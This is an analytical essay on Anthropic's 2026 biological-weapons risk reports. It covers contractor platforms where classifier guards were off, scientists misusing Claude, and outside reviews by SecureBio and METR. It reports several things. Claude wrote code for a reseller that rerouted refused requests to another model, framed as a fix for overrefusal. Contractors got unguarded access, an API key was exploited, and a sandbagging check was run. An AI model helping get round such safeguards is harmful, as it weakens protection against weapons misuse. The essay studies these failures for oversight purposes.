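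Anthropic had also cut back the one safeguard meant to detect jailbreaks in ordinary use. In 2025 it planned to run more powerful classifiers over conversations after they ended. These would not have to keep up with a live conversation, so they could catch things the guards missed and help measure how often people were discovering jailbreaks. By February Anthropic had "de-emphasized" this offline monitoring because the results weren't "actionable enough to prioritize". That may have been a sensible use of staff time, but it left the company more dependent on jailbreaks that people reported, sold or posted online, and less likely to learn of one that a lone attacker discovered and kept secret.

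Despite these gaps, thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepted the argument for low risk because attackers need a jailbreak, Anthropic can monitor them, and few people want to cause such harm, most of them unsophisticated. The second reason is weaker without offline monitoring, and the third would hold even if Claude had no safeguards. He also knew of no such attack and no serious failed attempt, but if so few people are trying, that would probably be true even if the safeguards were much easier to bypass.

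## What later disclosures showed about the safeguards

In February Anthropic treated the absence of any known public jailbreak as evidence that attackers could not easily get unguarded help from Claude. Meanwhile, contractors were using Claude on platforms where the classifier guards did not run, so they did not need a jailbreak. Anthropic discovered this only after publishing the February report, and disclosed it in the Risk Report of 14 August 2026. In September it also described five cases in which working scientists had used Claude in ways that could support weapons development.

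### The gap on the contractor platforms

Anthropic pays people to converse with its models and rate the answers through what it calls human feedback platforms. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access between May 2025 and April 2026, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

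The cause was a flag that marked traffic as internal, which switched off both the guards' blocking and the logging of anything they would have caught. The problem could therefore be found only in the raw transcripts, not in the safety records. The guards had never worked on these platforms since Anthropic first deployed them in May 2025, so there was no sudden drop in alerts for staff to notice. The regular checks that Anthropic described in February would not have found the problem either, because they compared the company's own service with Amazon's and Google's clouds, which are the routes customers use.

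Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. The Next Web quotes Anthropic as admitting that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", meaning the individuals and small groups in the known-weapons threat. In a footnote, Anthropic added that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

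The contractors' access most resembles the abuse of an exemption, one of the routes to help without safeguards that Anthropic published in February. The contractors had much the same freedom as exempt users, but with weaker vetting and no record of what the safeguards would have caught. There were almost five times as many contractors as exempt users, who numbered roughly 10,300.

In the earlier illustration, a 1 in 100,000 risk per exempt user gave a 10% chance of at least one case of misuse in a year. Adding 50,000 contractors with the same individual risk raises that chance to about 45%. The true risk per contractor could be higher because the vetting was poor, or lower because an attacker would have had no obvious way to know the safeguards were off before taking the job.

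Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Short conversations do suggest that people were doing the work they were paid for. But the February argument concerned attackers who need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and an attacker could get those answers through many short conversations. The 133 million exchanges average about 2,660 per person, or roughly 240 a month, so an attacker with an average workload would have had plenty of opportunity. The number of conversations each person had about biology would therefore be more informative than their length.

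### The search of the old transcripts

To check for misuse of the platforms, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, examine every message people sent during the affected period and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, working on the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of these. Of the remaining 440, all but 62 came from red teaming.

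Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) gives the same figures. Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, but found a handful of conversations that could have served either legitimate or harmful research.

This is good evidence against blatant misuse, because Sonnet 5 checked all of the traffic, not just a sample. If an attacker spread a project over ten conversations and Sonnet 5 had an independent 50% chance of flagging each one, all ten would escape only about once in 1,000 times. An attacker who passed the questions off as ordinary biology would be much harder to find. If each conversation had only a 2% chance of being flagged, all ten would escape 82% of the time. Anthropic's February list of threats included people who learn enough from questions that seem harmless, and a search for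 harmful content is least likely to catch them.

The reading sample has a different weakness. Red-teamers are supposed to ask for dangerous information, so an attacker in that job would look like a colleague doing it well, and someone reading the transcript might not recognise the misuse. Anthropic named red teaming as a route an attacker could use, yet its staff read only a small part of the red-teaming material. If they drew the 30 transcripts from the 378 that Sonnet 5 had flagged, and only one of the 378 was real misuse, they had a 92% chance of missing it. Even if 34 were real misuse, the chance of missing all of them was about 5%.

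The search therefore makes it unlikely that many contractors were openly seeking help with weapons. It cannot rule out one careful person seeking such help, which matters because the known-weapons verdict is about rare people who might cause enormous harm.

### How Anthropic revised the February verdict

In February, Anthropic rated its models' contribution to the risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible". In August, it raised the rating for the same period to "low". The Next Web quotes Anthropic as explaining that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Clubic gives the August rating as low but not negligible, which differs from the February rating only in dropping the word "very".

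Anthropic made the change mainly because it was concerned that the discovery implied "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", not because it had found an attack or thought the contractors had probably caused harm. This reasoning is sound, because finding a large route missing from Anthropic's list of threat variants makes it more likely that others are missing too, even if nobody used that route.

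thezvi agrees that the possibility of similar mistakes is the right thing to worry about. He is also struck by how long such errors last and how many people they affect. If somebody told him they had beaten the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had gone around them and not found a jailbreak to go through them. Most of Anthropic's published evidence for the guards came from people trying to get through. The bug bounty, the red teaming and the tests on known jailbreaks all measure how well the guards work when they are running, and they would have given the same results if the guards had been off for every contractor.

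A separate incident on the same platforms supports Anthropic's concern. In April 2026 an outside tip led the company to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model directly, and had used models outside their assigned work. Their access lasted several weeks, and for about two of them it included Claude Mythos Preview without the biological guards. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it, and reported that nobody had taken model weights or reached customer data. thezvi thinks it unlikely that anyone used this access for bioweapons work. He would worry far more about distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers.

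The size of the revision is hard to judge because Anthropic published no probability for either rating, and thezvi doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions. He accepts "low, but not negligible" as reasonable for now. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls the change a "quiet retroactive downgrade", and most press coverage led instead with Anthropic's higher rating for the risk of misconduct by its models. Still, Anthropic found the error itself, published it and corrected its earlier conclusion, and regular Risk Reports would not be worth much if companies did not do this.

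### The five cases of scientists using Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases in biology. The people involved in those cases were working scientists, and Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries.

| Research | Models named | What the guards did | Help from Claude, by Anthropic's account |
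|---|---|---|---|
| Altering the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more harmful | None | Blocked the request for help with a grant application | Later, editing of research documents |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 | Kept the work off the stronger models | Mainly clerical help with data analysis, ideas and study design |
| How poxviruses evade the immune system | Opus 5 | Let the work through | A complete draft of a grant application in about an hour |
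| Venom toxins, with medicines as the stated goal | None | Mostly let the work through | Building a catalogue of toxins and a system for designing new ones |
| Redesign of toxins for a national research programme | None | Mostly let the work through | Computational design and progress reports |

None of the five cases mentions Opus 4.6. Across the whole misuse report, users worked with Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, which concerned distillation, involved the newer Fable or Mythos models.

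Anthropic banned the scientists' accounts, but in three of the five cases its safeguards had mostly or entirely let the work through. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* simplified this, reporting that Anthropic had "blocked" the scientists. Anthropic also said that tests of its models are evidence of what the models can do, but can't show that anyone would use that ability to make weapons. It offered the cases as the real-world evidence that such tests can't provide. CBS News instead reported Anthropic as saying that the cases themselves had this limitation.

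Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* (2026) describes the chikungunya case, in which civilian researchers appeared to be applying for funding for work at a military research institute. The safeguards blocked the request in May 2026, and Anthropic's investigators then traced it to a platform that resold access to Claude. The platform served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer service. When Claude refused a sensitive request, the platform sent it to another company's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days, and Claude later helped edit documents from the same line of research. Claude had also written much of the code that diverted the requests, because the developers presented the task as a fix for excessive refusals.

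### Why Anthropic could not settle what the scientists intended

Anthropic writes of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm." But the same experiment can serve opposite purposes. Research on how bird flu adapts to mammals could help health authorities recognise a dangerous strain early, or help somebody create one. The poxvirus application proposed to weaken a virus, but knowing which genes let a virus evade the immune system would also help someone trying to keep or strengthen that ability.

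Even an honest explanation from a scientist might not settle the question. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. In Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, calls it "an incredibly nuanced situation" and says that nobody announces, like a comic-book villain, that they plan to kill everybody.

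According to Capital FM, Google reported in the same week that a person had tried to get its Gemini model to supply a complete guide to making weaponised biological agents. Anthropic regards such open requests as a sign that somebody is not very sophisticated. It had warned in its post on the safeguards for Claude Fable 5 that sophisticated actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

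The other warning signs are also ambiguous. All five cases involved people who got around Anthropic's regional restrictions, and some used anonymous email addresses or hid their location. But any scientist in those countries would have had to do something similar to use Claude, whatever their research was about. The researcher redesigning toxins told Claude to keep the agents' identities vague in official progress reports. This is more suspicious, although people also write vaguely to protect unpublished results. Anthropic considers such signs in combination with the subject of the work and the institution behind it. That is a reasonable basis for banning an account, but it does not establish that anyone was building a weapon.

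Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for both good and harm. Treating every hidden user at such an institution as a weapons developer would therefore be wrong most of the time.

### Which February assumptions the cases affect

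The known-weapons threat concerns people with basic technical training. None of the five cases involved such a person, so the cases provide little direct evidence about whether the guards stop novices. The absence of novices doesn't mean that few are trying, because Anthropic chose the "most notable and novel" activity it had found and did not publish a count of all attempts. It might have left out a novice whom the guards stopped at the first question.

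The scientists are closer to the expert-backed teams in the novel-weapons threat. Both toxin projects went ahead largely unhindered because the safeguards did not cover such work. Anthropic says this was by design, since it built the safeguards to keep novices from information about known weapons with catastrophic potential. The projects confirm that scientists were using Claude for work outside the safeguards' scope, but they do not show the safeguards failing at their intended task. Both also involved toxins that cannot spread from person to person, so they fall well short of the pandemic-scale weapons that Anthropic worries about most.

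The bird flu case bears on Anthropic's claim that its less protected models can offer an attacker little help. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 over several weeks. Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical and much less than a stronger model would have given, and it says the safeguards confined the work to weaker models. If so, the two levels of protection worked as intended. But the estimate is Anthropic's own reading of the conversations, not a measurement. A professional virologist who keeps using a tool for weeks presumably finds it useful, even if it gives them no new ideas.

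Anthropic also states that tests "clearly showed" that its 2025 models, such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own virology trial, in which Claude helped experts considerably, though fatal errors remained. Anthropic says the evidence is no longer certain for its current models. Opus 4.6 came out between the models Anthropic cites as examples of the two groups, and the misuse report does not place it in either.

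Two of the cases are also relevant to how long an attacker needs access. The bird flu work fits Anthropic's assumption of sustained help over weeks, but the poxvirus application does not, because Opus 5 produced the hypothesis, experimental design, statistical plan and fallback options in about an hour. A grant application is far from a finished experiment, and Opus 5 is newer than the model Anthropic assessed in February. Still, the user got a detailed research plan in one session, a possibility that Anthropic had conceded would make it less confident in its safeguards.

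In February Anthropic also counted on detecting misuse and responding to it. The September report partly supports this, since its investigators found the scientists, and in the chikungunya case a block by the guards alerted the investigators. But they also found that the reselling platform sent some of its traffic through a service that keeps no record of conversations. The poxvirus application came from an account that more than a dozen unrelated customers shared. Such conditions make it difficult to follow one person's questions over several months, which is the pattern Anthropic expects from someone making a known weapon. Bans are also less effective than they seem if a banned operator can return within days.

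The platform's practice of sending refused requests elsewhere bears on the distinction between marginal and absolute risk. It is a real example of a situation Anthropic had described in general terms, in which a user refused by Claude finds weaker safeguards at another company. Claude's refusal may have made little difference to the outcome for that user, which suggests that Claude's marginal contribution to the risk was small. The practice also means that good safeguards at one company protect the public less than readers would conclude from that company's own figures.

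Anthropic concludes that classifiers can't separate good uses from bad ones in advanced biology, and that the only safe way to offer such abilities is through programmes for trusted users. It wants to verify users' identities and institutions, and to keep enough data to detect misuse. This would address the main problem in the toxin cases, where no one could tell the purpose from the content alone. But it would increase the number of people working without the full safeguards, and make safety depend more on vetting and monitoring, which had been missing or inadequate on the contractor platforms for eleven months.

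## Reviews by outsiders who saw non-public material

Many open questions about the February report concern facts that Anthropic has not made public, such as how it vets exempt users and how many universal jailbreaks its testers found. An outsider with access to those facts could say whether they support Anthropic's conclusions while keeping the facts confidential. SecureBio has reviewed the chemical and biological (CB) case. METR's reviews cover other dangers, but more is public about METR's methods and conclusions than about SecureBio's.

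### SecureBio's review

SecureBio is a non-profit that researches ways to delay, detect and defend against catastrophic pandemics, according to Tessa and Anemone (2026) in *GCBR Organization Updates, June 2026*, a newsletter on biological risks. A later published description of SecureBio's report on Anthropic covers the terms of access but not the findings. Under those terms, an outside assessor receives all the non-public data behind a risk verdict, gets answers to follow-up questions, and draws public conclusions about the risk. The description doesn't make clear whether SecureBio itself worked under all these terms or was recommending them for future reviews.

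The same description leaves out the reviewers' names, the date, who paid for the work and whether Anthropic could edit the text. It also omits whether SecureBio agreed with Anthropic about known or novel weapons, what SecureBio thought of the redactions, what it recommended and how Anthropic replied. The existence of SecureBio's review is therefore not evidence for or against either rating.

The description also refers only to a recent Anthropic Risk Report, which could mean the February edition or the August one. If SecureBio reviewed the August edition, it was judging newer models, a revised threshold for novel weapons and a report that disclosed the gap on the contractor platforms. Agreement with that report would not show that the February argument was sound.

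### What full access could settle

For known weapons, the most useful non-public figures a reviewer could see are how long Anthropic took to fix each jailbreak, how many applicants for exemptions it rejected, and how often different groups of testers found the same universal jailbreak. A reviewer could also read the one redacted threat variant and say whether it was more or less worrying than the other seven.

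Access to raw results would help reviewers most in assessing the risk from novel weapons. A reviewer could see how many experts found each plan in the creative biology trial alarming. With Anthropic's unpublished risk model, the reviewer could also change the assumptions one at a time. The rating would be much more convincing if the estimated uplift stayed below Anthropic's threshold under most reasonable assumptions than if one small change pushed the estimate above it.

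The graded protocols from the virology trial would also show which of the two published counts of critical failures for Opus 4.6 is right.

A reviewer can tell readers a good deal about the redactions without disclosing them, for example by saying that none of them changed the reviewer's opinion. That statement would be of almost no use to an attacker.

### METR's reviews of the other sections

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a report separate from the chemical and biological one. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and other materials, including five passages missing from the public version. The review summarises Anthropic's argument and the redactions, and finds that the report generally represented its evidence clearly, although more analysis would have improved it in places.

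Besides giving METR the redacted passages to review, Anthropic had shared them with an internal Stress-Testing Team and with its technical employees more broadly. These internal readers know the company's systems better than outsiders do, but Anthropic employs them and the public doesn't see their objections.

METR was more critical of the February Risk Report's section on automated research. It accepted the section's conclusion, but relied on later evidence. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence, but it considered the staff survey weak and thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

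A reviewer of the CB sections could reach a similarly divided judgement. Few people want to cause a pandemic, so the risk from known weapons might be very low even if Anthropic had shown little about its safeguards. A reviewer who endorsed the rating without comment would hide that weakness, which would matter more with the next model, when the same argument would have to cover greater abilities.

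METR filled the gap with later experience, but a CB reviewer would find that harder. If a model could do most of a researcher's job, its developer would probably notice within a few months. Pandemic attacks, however, are so rare that a few months without one provide almost no information about the risk. Suppose the annual chance of an attack is either 0.1% or 1%. Three months without an attack would be about 99.97% likely in the first case and 99.75% likely in the second, so they would barely help us tell the two cases apart.

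### How Anthropic responded to METR

METR published two versions of each review because Anthropic was changing its text. For the Sabotage Risk Report, METR reviewed the 11 February version and then one that Anthropic shared on 3 March. It also reviewed two versions of the section on automated research, and it expected the content of the public text to change in line with its updated review, though the exact wording might differ. Each review has an appendix that explains the process and the differences between the two versions.

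METR recommends reading its original review of the research section because it assesses the report as Anthropic first submitted it. This is a good rule for any such review. If a company published only the review of its corrected report, readers would not learn how reliable its unaided work was. They need to know that because Anthropic will write many more Risk Reports than outsiders will review.

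The reviews also took time, with METR's first sabotage review appearing about a month after the report and its review of the research section about ten weeks after the Risk Report. By then Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, and thezvi describes the jump from Opus 4.6 to that model as worth several release cycles. A similar delay would matter more for novel weapons than for known ones, because a review of what Opus 4.6 could not do is weak evidence about what a much stronger successor can do. Findings about the safeguards against known weapons could remain useful for longer, since the same safeguards protect several models.

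Anthropic has also changed its rules on external review, but it does not attribute the changes to METR or SecureBio in its list of policy changes. In April, after METR's sabotage review and before METR's review of the research section, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request reviews and approve reviewers.

### Whether reviewers knew about the gap on the contractor platforms

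The classifier guards did not run on Anthropic's contractor platforms until April 2026. METR had published its sabotage review by then, and its May review did not cover weapons. The Next Web does not report whether Anthropic told any outside reviewer about the gap before disclosing it in August, and the description of SecureBio's review doesn't mention the gap.

Whether Anthropic could or should have told SecureBio about the problem depends partly on when SecureBio did its work. If SecureBio finished reviewing the February report before Anthropic discovered the problem, Anthropic could not have told it. If SecureBio was still working on that report afterwards, Anthropic should have told it, since the company later raised its own rating because of the problem. If SecureBio reviewed the August edition, it would have had the disclosure from the start.

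A reviewer who saw everything Anthropic used to reach its February verdict would probably still have missed the gap on the contractor platforms. Anthropic had not considered those platforms, so it had no reason to include data about them, and its safety logs did not show the problem. A reviewer could have asked whether any users lacked the guards, but Anthropic's staff would presumably have described only the exemptions they knew about.

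To find the gap, the reviewer would have had to test the system itself, for example by sending a prompt that the guards should block through every route people use to reach Claude. Anthropic has allowed some testing of this sort in another area. According to thezvi, a METR staff member looked for weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its own AI agents and found several new ones, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. thezvi at first took this to be good news, then decided it wasn't, because the worst known weaknesses still existed.

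The UK AI Security Institute's search for jailbreaks is the closest equivalent for biology. Its testers had private access, but they tested the safeguards where those were running and were not asked to judge whether the whole argument for low risk was sound. A reviewer of that argument needs the results of such tests and also has to ask which parts of the system nobody has tested.

### An internal review by Claude

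For the August report, Anthropic tried a review with much wider access. The Next Web reports that the company gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and the company's codebase, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what Anthropic knew. In a review that took 24 minutes, the model first acknowledged that a Claude model has a conflict of interest when assessing Anthropic's account of Claude models, and called the text candid and largely faithful.

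It also made three criticisms. One section was more reassuring than the full record justified. The report relied on a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, and that mechanism had failed repeatedly. Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that the model considered among the most informative about alignment, although Anthropic could have published a less detailed account. Anthropic printed the criticisms and called them fair. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, but published the report without doing so.

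None of the three criticisms, as The Next Web describes them, concerns chemical or biological weapons. The exercise is still relevant to the CB redactions because it shows that somebody with access to the underlying records can identify a redaction as excessive and suggest what to publish instead. An outside reviewer would need similar access to suggest a replacement, since the redacted copy doesn't show what a safe summary could contain.

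The model also had access to internal messages, which SecureBio's terms, as described, would not necessarily provide. Data used for a verdict can't show what staff knew and left out. The review reported, for example, that senior people had disagreed about whether to raise the rating for misalignment. However, Anthropic built the reviewer, chose its instructions and decided what to publish, so its review can't replace an outside one. The model might be more useful as a tool for an outside review if an independent organisation wrote the instructions and checked the results against the original records.

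### SecureBio's independence

SecureBio advised Anthropic on its threat models and helped build several of the tests in the February report, so it has knowledge that few other reviewers have. According to Epoch AI, its Virology Capabilities Test is one of the three benchmarks that AI developers use most often for biological risk. SecureBio also runs private tests on models from several companies, and Tessa and Anemone report that it has completed a set of very difficult biology tasks for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A reviewer with this experience can quickly recognise a poorly run test and can compare Claude with its competitors, while someone new to the field might spend most of a short review learning what the scores mean.

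SecureBio has a conflict of interest over the tests, but it affects only part of Anthropic's case. For known weapons, high scores on SecureBio's tests support Anthropic's existing concession that its stronger models may be able to help an attacker. For novel weapons, Anthropic gave more weight to human trials and expert interviews than to automated scores. The conflict matters most for the models under ASL-2. Anthropic left Haiku 4.5 without classifier guards even though it scored only slightly below Opus 4.6 on a virology task that SecureBio helped build. A reviewer from SecureBio would have to decide whether SecureBio's own test could reliably tell which models need the guards.

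SecureBio's advice on the threat models is a more serious problem, because the rest of the argument depends on those models. If SecureBio, while advising Anthropic, encouraged or accepted the assumption that attackers need months of help, its reviewers may be less likely to question that assumption later. This could happen even if they are honest, because people who have worked with an assumption for years often stop noticing that it is one.

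A favourable review can be weaker evidence when the reviewer shares the company's assumptions. Suppose a safety case has a 20% chance of a serious flaw, and the reviewer never objects to a sound one. If the reviewer would catch a serious flaw 60% of the time, a favourable review lowers the chance of a flaw to about 9%. If the reviewer shares the company's assumptions and would catch it only 20% of the time, the chance is still about 17%. An unfavourable review would be equally convincing from either reviewer, or perhaps more convincing from the one with closer ties to the company.

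SecureBio may also have an interest in staying on good terms with AI developers, who give it early access to models and use its tests. Mueller and Donoughe report that SecureBio's AI team tripled in size during 2025, and a growing organisation has more to lose if a large developer stops cooperating. But SecureBio doesn't depend on Anthropic alone, since it works with Anthropic's competitors and the government. It has published unwelcome results about a company that gave it early access, such as the low refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on high-risk questions. And an organisation devoted to preventing pandemics has some incentive to find the risk high, which would make its agreement with a low rating more persuasive.

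METR's record suggests that a reviewer with an existing relationship with Anthropic can still criticize it. METR had already reviewed the Sabotage Risk Report, and it used private information from an earlier review when it judged the section on automated research. It still concluded that Anthropic had not supported its own verdict. Readers could see this independence because METR published its reasoning, its process and both versions of its opinion. Without the same details for SecureBio, it is harder to rule out its past work with Anthropic as a source of bias.

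A reviewer with no connection to Anthropic would avoid the conflict of interest but might produce a worse review, since few organisations know both virology and AI testing. It would be better to divide the work among several reviewers. METR reviewed only one section, which shows that one reviewer doesn't have to cover the whole report. SecureBio could assess the biological evidence, terrorism specialists who had not advised Anthropic could examine its assumptions about attackers, and a security firm could test whether the safeguards were running on every way of accessing the model.

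Anthropic does not routinely have outsiders review its evidence on chemical and biological (CB) risk. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, it let third parties examine a nearly finished version for other dangers, including those from autonomous behaviour, but it disclosed no comparable outside assessment of CB risk.

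## Assessments made from public documents alone

Most people who assess Anthropic's CB case have only its published reports and system cards to work from. The blogger thezvi has assessed the case for several Claude models this way. In September 2026, a group of outside reviewers also worked from public documents, but assessed only Anthropic's judgement that Claude Mythos 5.1 does not cross the novel-weapons threshold.

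### The Opus 4.6 system card

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary from February, thezvi wrote that Anthropic was right to release the model under ASL-3. If he took the biology results at face value, he saw too little progress since Opus 4.5 to call for stronger protections. But he thought Anthropic's way of making such decisions was "breaking down" and could not be relied on to give the right answer for Claude Opus 5. He was less certain about the release earlier in the commentary, where he complained that outside testers had only days with new models. He said he would probably have been comfortable with the release if the model had been properly tested.

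thezvi's main objection is that Claude keeps passing the tests and Anthropic then decides by impression. He adds that a model can pass even a "rule-in" test and still be ruled out. In biology this is only partly fair. The rule-in score for the long virology tasks was evidence that a model needed ASL-3, and Anthropic did apply ASL-3. For novel weapons, Anthropic often had no rule-in score to ignore, because it had never set a pass mark for creative biology. He has a stronger case when he calls it unacceptable that Anthropic still described its threat model for the next level as preliminary. He also wanted new biology tests before the next major release, and Anthropic replaced its novel-weapons tests in April.

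He was also suspicious that scores on the openly dangerous tests had hardly moved while scores on harmless ones had risen. The published scores fit that pattern, since creative biology improved between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 while the virology results stayed flat or fell. One possible cause is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read 1,000 random transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, and staff who reviewed the ones it flagged found no explicit sandbagging. If Sonnet 4.5 could recognise every case, finding none in 1,000 transcripts makes a rate above 0.3% unlikely. Anthropic concedes, however, that this check could easily miss subtle sandbagging that the model never mentions in its reasoning.

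There are more mundane explanations. The long virology tasks were already saturated, and removing some training data could have kept virology scores down without affecting scores on harmless tasks. Readers of the public documents can't tell how much each factor contributed.

On the creative biology trial, thezvi remarked that some people would call a doubling of performance "substantial uplift", and he was not much reassured that none of the plans would work from start to finish. By August his standard was more demanding. A 1.42-fold uplift in a study of 2025 models did not worry him much, since AI speeds up nearly all mental work. He would worry about something more like a tenfold acceleration, and most of all about people doing things they could not otherwise do. By that standard, the February doubling is not alarming in itself. It matters more whether anyone produced a plan they could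 not have made without Claude, and the published results don't show whether anyone did.

thezvi also quotes two specialists. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk, called the decision process "objectively nuts" and observed that almost nobody was pressing Anthropic or its competitors to do better. He had some sympathy for Anthropic, which in his view was being slandered by a competitor's chief executive for inviting such pressure. Chris Painter of METR made a more general point. Question-and-answer tests can no longer rule out much, he said, and the alternatives are either quick surveys or slow and expensive trials. He asked whether society would then wait to act until somebody had shown that a danger was real from end to end. Anthropic's novel-weapons rating is already in that position, since its automated tests no longer rule the danger out and nobody has demonstrated it. At a minimum,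 Painter wanted developers to keep collecting evidence and publishing it, so that other people can decide how to react. He also urged companies and the rest of society to think about how technology could protect people against the risks of AI.

### The CB sections of the Risk Reports

thezvi accepted the February argument about known weapons. On novel weapons he agreed that Opus 4.6 was not fully capable, but called it "somewhat there" because it made the work substantially easier. This is a bigger disagreement than it sounds. In its summary, Anthropic said the model was not yet able to give well-resourced actors any uplift in producing such weapons, and a model that makes the work substantially easier does give uplift.

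Thezvi was also uneasy about the security of the model weights. Nobody has reported a serious attempt to steal them, but he suspects that thieves may be saving a method that would work only once, or may already have the weights and be keeping quiet. If so, the lack of known thefts is weak evidence that the security is good.

thezvi, a frequent critic of Anthropic, did not object to the company's secrecy about safeguards. Anthropic withholds the details because somebody could exploit them, and he thought it seemed right not to discuss them in this area. He was therefore willing to take part of the known-weapons case on trust.

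The August report drew more disagreement. Anthropic assumes that AI makes little difference to well-resourced groups seeking known weapons, because they could already make them. thezvi replies that making something much easier still matters. He is probably right, since more groups might start a project if it were cheaper and quicker.

He also thinks Anthropic's probabilities for novel weapons are too low, particularly the chance that a large state would try if it expected to succeed, and the chance of an accidental release. He gives no figures of his own, but the risk estimate is sensitive to these probabilities. If the chance of an attempt were 50% instead of Anthropic's maximum of 10%, and the other two steps stayed at Anthropic's maximum, the risk from ten such states would be nearly 10% per decade, about five times Anthropic's highest estimate. Yet thezvi had guessed in his commentary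 on the February report that there had so far been no serious attempts at anything like this, which fits a lower figure better.

A third dispute concerns Anthropic's argument that a single conversation would be of limited use, partly because the model has poor strategic judgement. thezvi calls this a confusion, because the attacker might need a particular fact or technique rather than a strategy. The expert panel had made a similar complaint about Opus 4.6's judgement, so thezvi's objection also applies to the February report. A team with expert backing can supply its own judgement.

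### The review of the Mythos 5.1 decision

The September reviewers agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to cross the novel-weapons threshold. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary by thezvi, reaches the same view, partly because ordinary science benchmarks elsewhere in the system card showed only gradual improvement. Scores rose from 42% to 46% for protein design and from 72.5% to 77.6% for bioinformatics. He describes the novel-weapons evaluations as having drifted into "vibe checks". He accepts this while he trusts the people doing the checking, as he so far trusts Anthropic and OpenAI, but he doesn't think regulation can rely on it.

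The reviewers' first complaint was that there were too few experts. Anthropic's verdict depended mostly on expert opinion, and some of the exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemistry. Anthropic reports that no expert has yet given a model the top score on its scale of 0 to 4, which means the model is equal to a world-leading specialist. If nine experts all withhold that score, the share of such experts who would give it could still be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence, or 63% if there are only three experts, as in chemistry.

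The three chemists also disagreed, with two considering the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third giving it zero. This gap may reflect how each of them used the model as much as what it can do. But the shortage of chemists probably matters less than the shortage of biologists. The earlier threshold required harm far beyond COVID-19, and thezvi observed that one could presumably delete the word "chemical" from it.

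The reviewers do not discuss the public result that is hardest to reconcile with Anthropic's verdict. Anthropic and an outside organisation, Frontier Design Group, ran an exercise that paired each of five PhD-level biologists with an expert in using language models. The teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' submissions from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise.

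The novel-weapons threshold concerns whether a model can stand in for scarce experts. The exercise does not show that it can. The teams only made plans, the specialists still noticed technical problems that the model missed, and Anthropic describes no team that worked without the model. An ordinary plant pathologist is also much easier to recruit than one of the few hundred people the threshold refers to. Still, the exercise is a reason to be less confident in the verdict than the reviewers were.

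They were most concerned that no third party had assessed Anthropic's conclusion about chemical and biological risk. Dyno Therapeutics graded the RNA test, and independent experts graded the crop exercise. Anthropic also says that external evaluators inform its risk decisions in general. But grading a test is a much narrower job than deciding whether all the tests together justify the conclusion.

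### The estimate that humans had more resources

The reviewers also suspected that the RNA test did not draw out the model's full ability. They estimated that human participants had 2 to 10 times the resources of Mythos 5.1. They priced the model's allowance of one million tokens (the units of text it reads and writes) at $50, and an hour of a suitable scientist's time at $150 to $250.

| Comparison | Human participant | Model | Human resources as a multiple of the model's |
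|---|---|---|---|
| Time, standard test | 2 to 3 hours | 2 hours of tool use | 1 to 1.5 |
| Cost, one attempt | $300 to $750 | $50 | 6 to 15 |
| Cost, all eight attempts | $300 to $750 | $400 | 0.75 to 1.9 |
| Cost, one attempt in the extended test | $300 to $750 | $100 | 3 to 7.5 |

The reviewers' prices therefore give a range of 6 to 15, not 2 to 10. The middle of their assumptions, two and a half hours at $200 an hour, gives 10. The ratio would fall to 2 only if an attempt cost at least $150, and the graphics processor that the model used for up to two hours is unlikely to account for the other $100. On cost alone, the reviewers' figures support a stronger claim than the one they made, though they may have made allowances that they don't explain.

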